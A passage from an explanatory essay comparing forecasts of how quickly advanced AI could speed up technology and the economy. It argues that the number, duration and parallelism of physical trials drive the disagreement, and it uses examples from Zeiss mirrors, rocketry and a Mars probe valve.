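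Smith thinks pooling could also capture knowledge that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith believes nobody can fully explain how, because the skill consists of many small tricks known to different employees. A factory could record its workers and machines with cameras, gloves and other sensors. An AI could then combine the records, suggest small changes, see which ones worked, and quickly try another set. Many changes would fail, so the factory would still need trials, but it could run them faster. Smith doesn't describe a factory that has done this.

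Forethought makes a similar proposal for ordinary jobs. If a thousand people in each job recorded their work for four months, an AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. The plan relies on AI first getting good enough at AI research to invent a way to learn from as few examples as people need. Forethought argues that such a method would work in the physical world even if AI developed it on digital tasks, because learning methods carry over to new tasks better than the skills they produce. For example, AlphaZero's method mastered both chess and Go, although a program trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought expects this to let AI automate most work in competitive industries within about a year of an intelligence explosion. It guesses that a shortage of data would at most double the length of the explosion itself.

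Reed objects that learning efficiently doesn't help if the data don't exist, and that getting them takes slow, sequential practice in the world. Some of the data come from customers and competitors, who don't know what they will do until they face a real choice. He compares this with a twelve-hour board game he plays, where he spends weeks planning for each game and his plan is useless within minutes because the other players don't do what he expected. An AI company would therefore have to put its models to work throughout the economy, or set up its own businesses, before the models became superhuman at most things.

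Forethought's recordings would answer part of this objection. An AI could learn from them how people weld tanks and assemble valves today, and a thousand people can record at the same time. But 300 years of recorded welding won't show how a new engine burns, because none of the welders has built one. Reed's point about customers hardly applies to an engine, which doesn't change its behaviour in response to the designer's strategy. A company with a test stand can get its own data without selling anything.

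Pooling has limits too. Companies guard their data because it often sets them apart, and Forethought expects some to share it only if the resulting AI works for them alone. Learning would then be slower than if every company contributed. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so a thousand copies running tests could all overlook the same cause.

Cotra expects trials to multiply much faster than this. In an interview with Wiblin, she described how AIs and robots could eventually do everything needed to make more AIs and robots. On this view, growth in rich economies need not stay at 2% a year. Growth was perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and it rose as larger populations produced more ideas, which helped feed still larger populations. A robot population could grow much faster than a human one.

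Cotra thinks there's a good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. She calls this 10,000 years of progress, but people made most of those changes quite recently, so it amounts to fewer than 10,000 years at the modern pace. If robots and test stands doubled every month, there would be a thousand times as many after ten months, but a one-year endurance test would still take a year.

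### What the forecasts assume about trials

Few of these authors discuss trials directly, so some entries in the table are interpretations of what they wrote:

| Forecast | Trials needed | Time per trial | Trials at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: biology at least ten times as fast | Fewer, but never below some minimum | Often months or years, though better methods can shorten some | Very many |
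| Narayanan and Kapoor: decades to transform most fields | Many, in real workplaces | Long, because errors are costly and people are cautious | Few until AI is in wide use |
| Reed: no quick superintelligence from a data centre | Many, since the records don't exist | As long as real customers and events take | As many as customers allow |
| Forethought: most work in competitive industries within about a year | As many as a person needs, or fewer | Normal working pace | Thousands of workers recorded together |
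| Kording: large but limited gains | Enough that thought can't replace them all | Clinical trials stay slow | Limited by physical capacity, which grows slowly |
| Chollet: able people are near the limit of intelligence | Nearly as many as able people with good tools | No assumption | No assumption |
| Cotra: technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after superhuman AI | Few enough to fit into that time | Short | Very many, once robots build robots |

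Fairly small disagreements about how many trials are needed, how long each takes and how many can run at once can produce very different forecasts. Suppose one engineer thinks an AI would need 100 week-long trials to develop a new engine and could run 20 at once. The work would take five weeks. Another expects 500 month-long trials, with five running at once, which would take 100 months. They differ by a factor of about four or five on each quantity, but their forecasts differ nearly ninetyfold. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview with Cotra, experts disagree about AI's impact by a factor of 1,000. A tenfold difference on each of the three quantities would be enough to explain a gap that large.

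This comparison also shows that some forecasts don't conflict. Chollet's view is about how much a mind learns from each trial, so he could be right and progress could still be very fast if trials were short and many ran at once. Smith similarly argues that AI could transform production without being much smarter than a person.

Other disagreements are about what to measure. In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra said he was asking when AI would reach the last job, which depends on the most cautious hospitals and law firms, while she wanted to know where the first explosive effects would appear. A single company with its own robots and test range might develop a new rocket in a year, even if most of the economy took decades to change.

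Despite their different conclusions, Reed and Forethought also agree that AI systems lack the data for most real jobs and will have to collect it. Reed doubts that they can do so quickly, or judge from inside a data centre whether they are improving. But he expects the world to look nothing like today's in 50 years, so he and Forethought disagree mostly about how quickly AI gets practice and who provides it.

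### Working through one technology at a time

Epoch AI proposes to make such forecasts more concrete in three steps. Researchers would first choose a technology and define it exactly, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself and sends them onwards. They would then state their assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control. Finally, they would estimate how long those workers would take to develop the technology, and vary the assumptions to see how the estimate changes.

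The one public example that Epoch AI found is Damon Binder's study of energy production after AI has matched people. Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double within weeks. If he is right, a shortage of energy wouldn't hold back such an economy for long. But the estimate depends on robots that can already mine, manufacture and install, and somebody would have to develop those robots first.

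People have sometimes worked out technologies long before anyone built them. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used the rocket equation to show that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI admits that it chose these successes to support its case and that a list of failures might be discouraging.

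Such studies can miss how much testing a design will need. Tsiolkovsky's calculation showed that a liquid-fuelled rocket was physically possible, but not that engineers would need thousands of firings to make one large engine burn steadily. To forecast a date, researchers would also have to estimate how many trials each part would need. They could ask how closely the part resembles something already built, how many tests that took, how long each test lasted, and how many had to wait for earlier results.

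Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that researchers can start by asking what a billion AIs could do if they were only as good as the best human experts. If these AIs could develop a technology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too. Otherwise, researchers would at least learn what the AIs lacked. It might be a better theory, which a smarter AI might find, or the results of a ten-year corrosion test.

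For the imaginary Mars probe, such a study might find that navigation needs no practice flights and that the thrusters need a few dozen short test firings, which could run at the same time. A new kind of valve could take far longer. The leak that probably destroyed Mars Observer developed over eleven months in space, so a realistic ground test would take about eleven months, and a redesigned valve might need another eleven. The quickest solution may be to search the records for a valve that has already survived a long flight and design the fuel system around it, if a suitable one exists.
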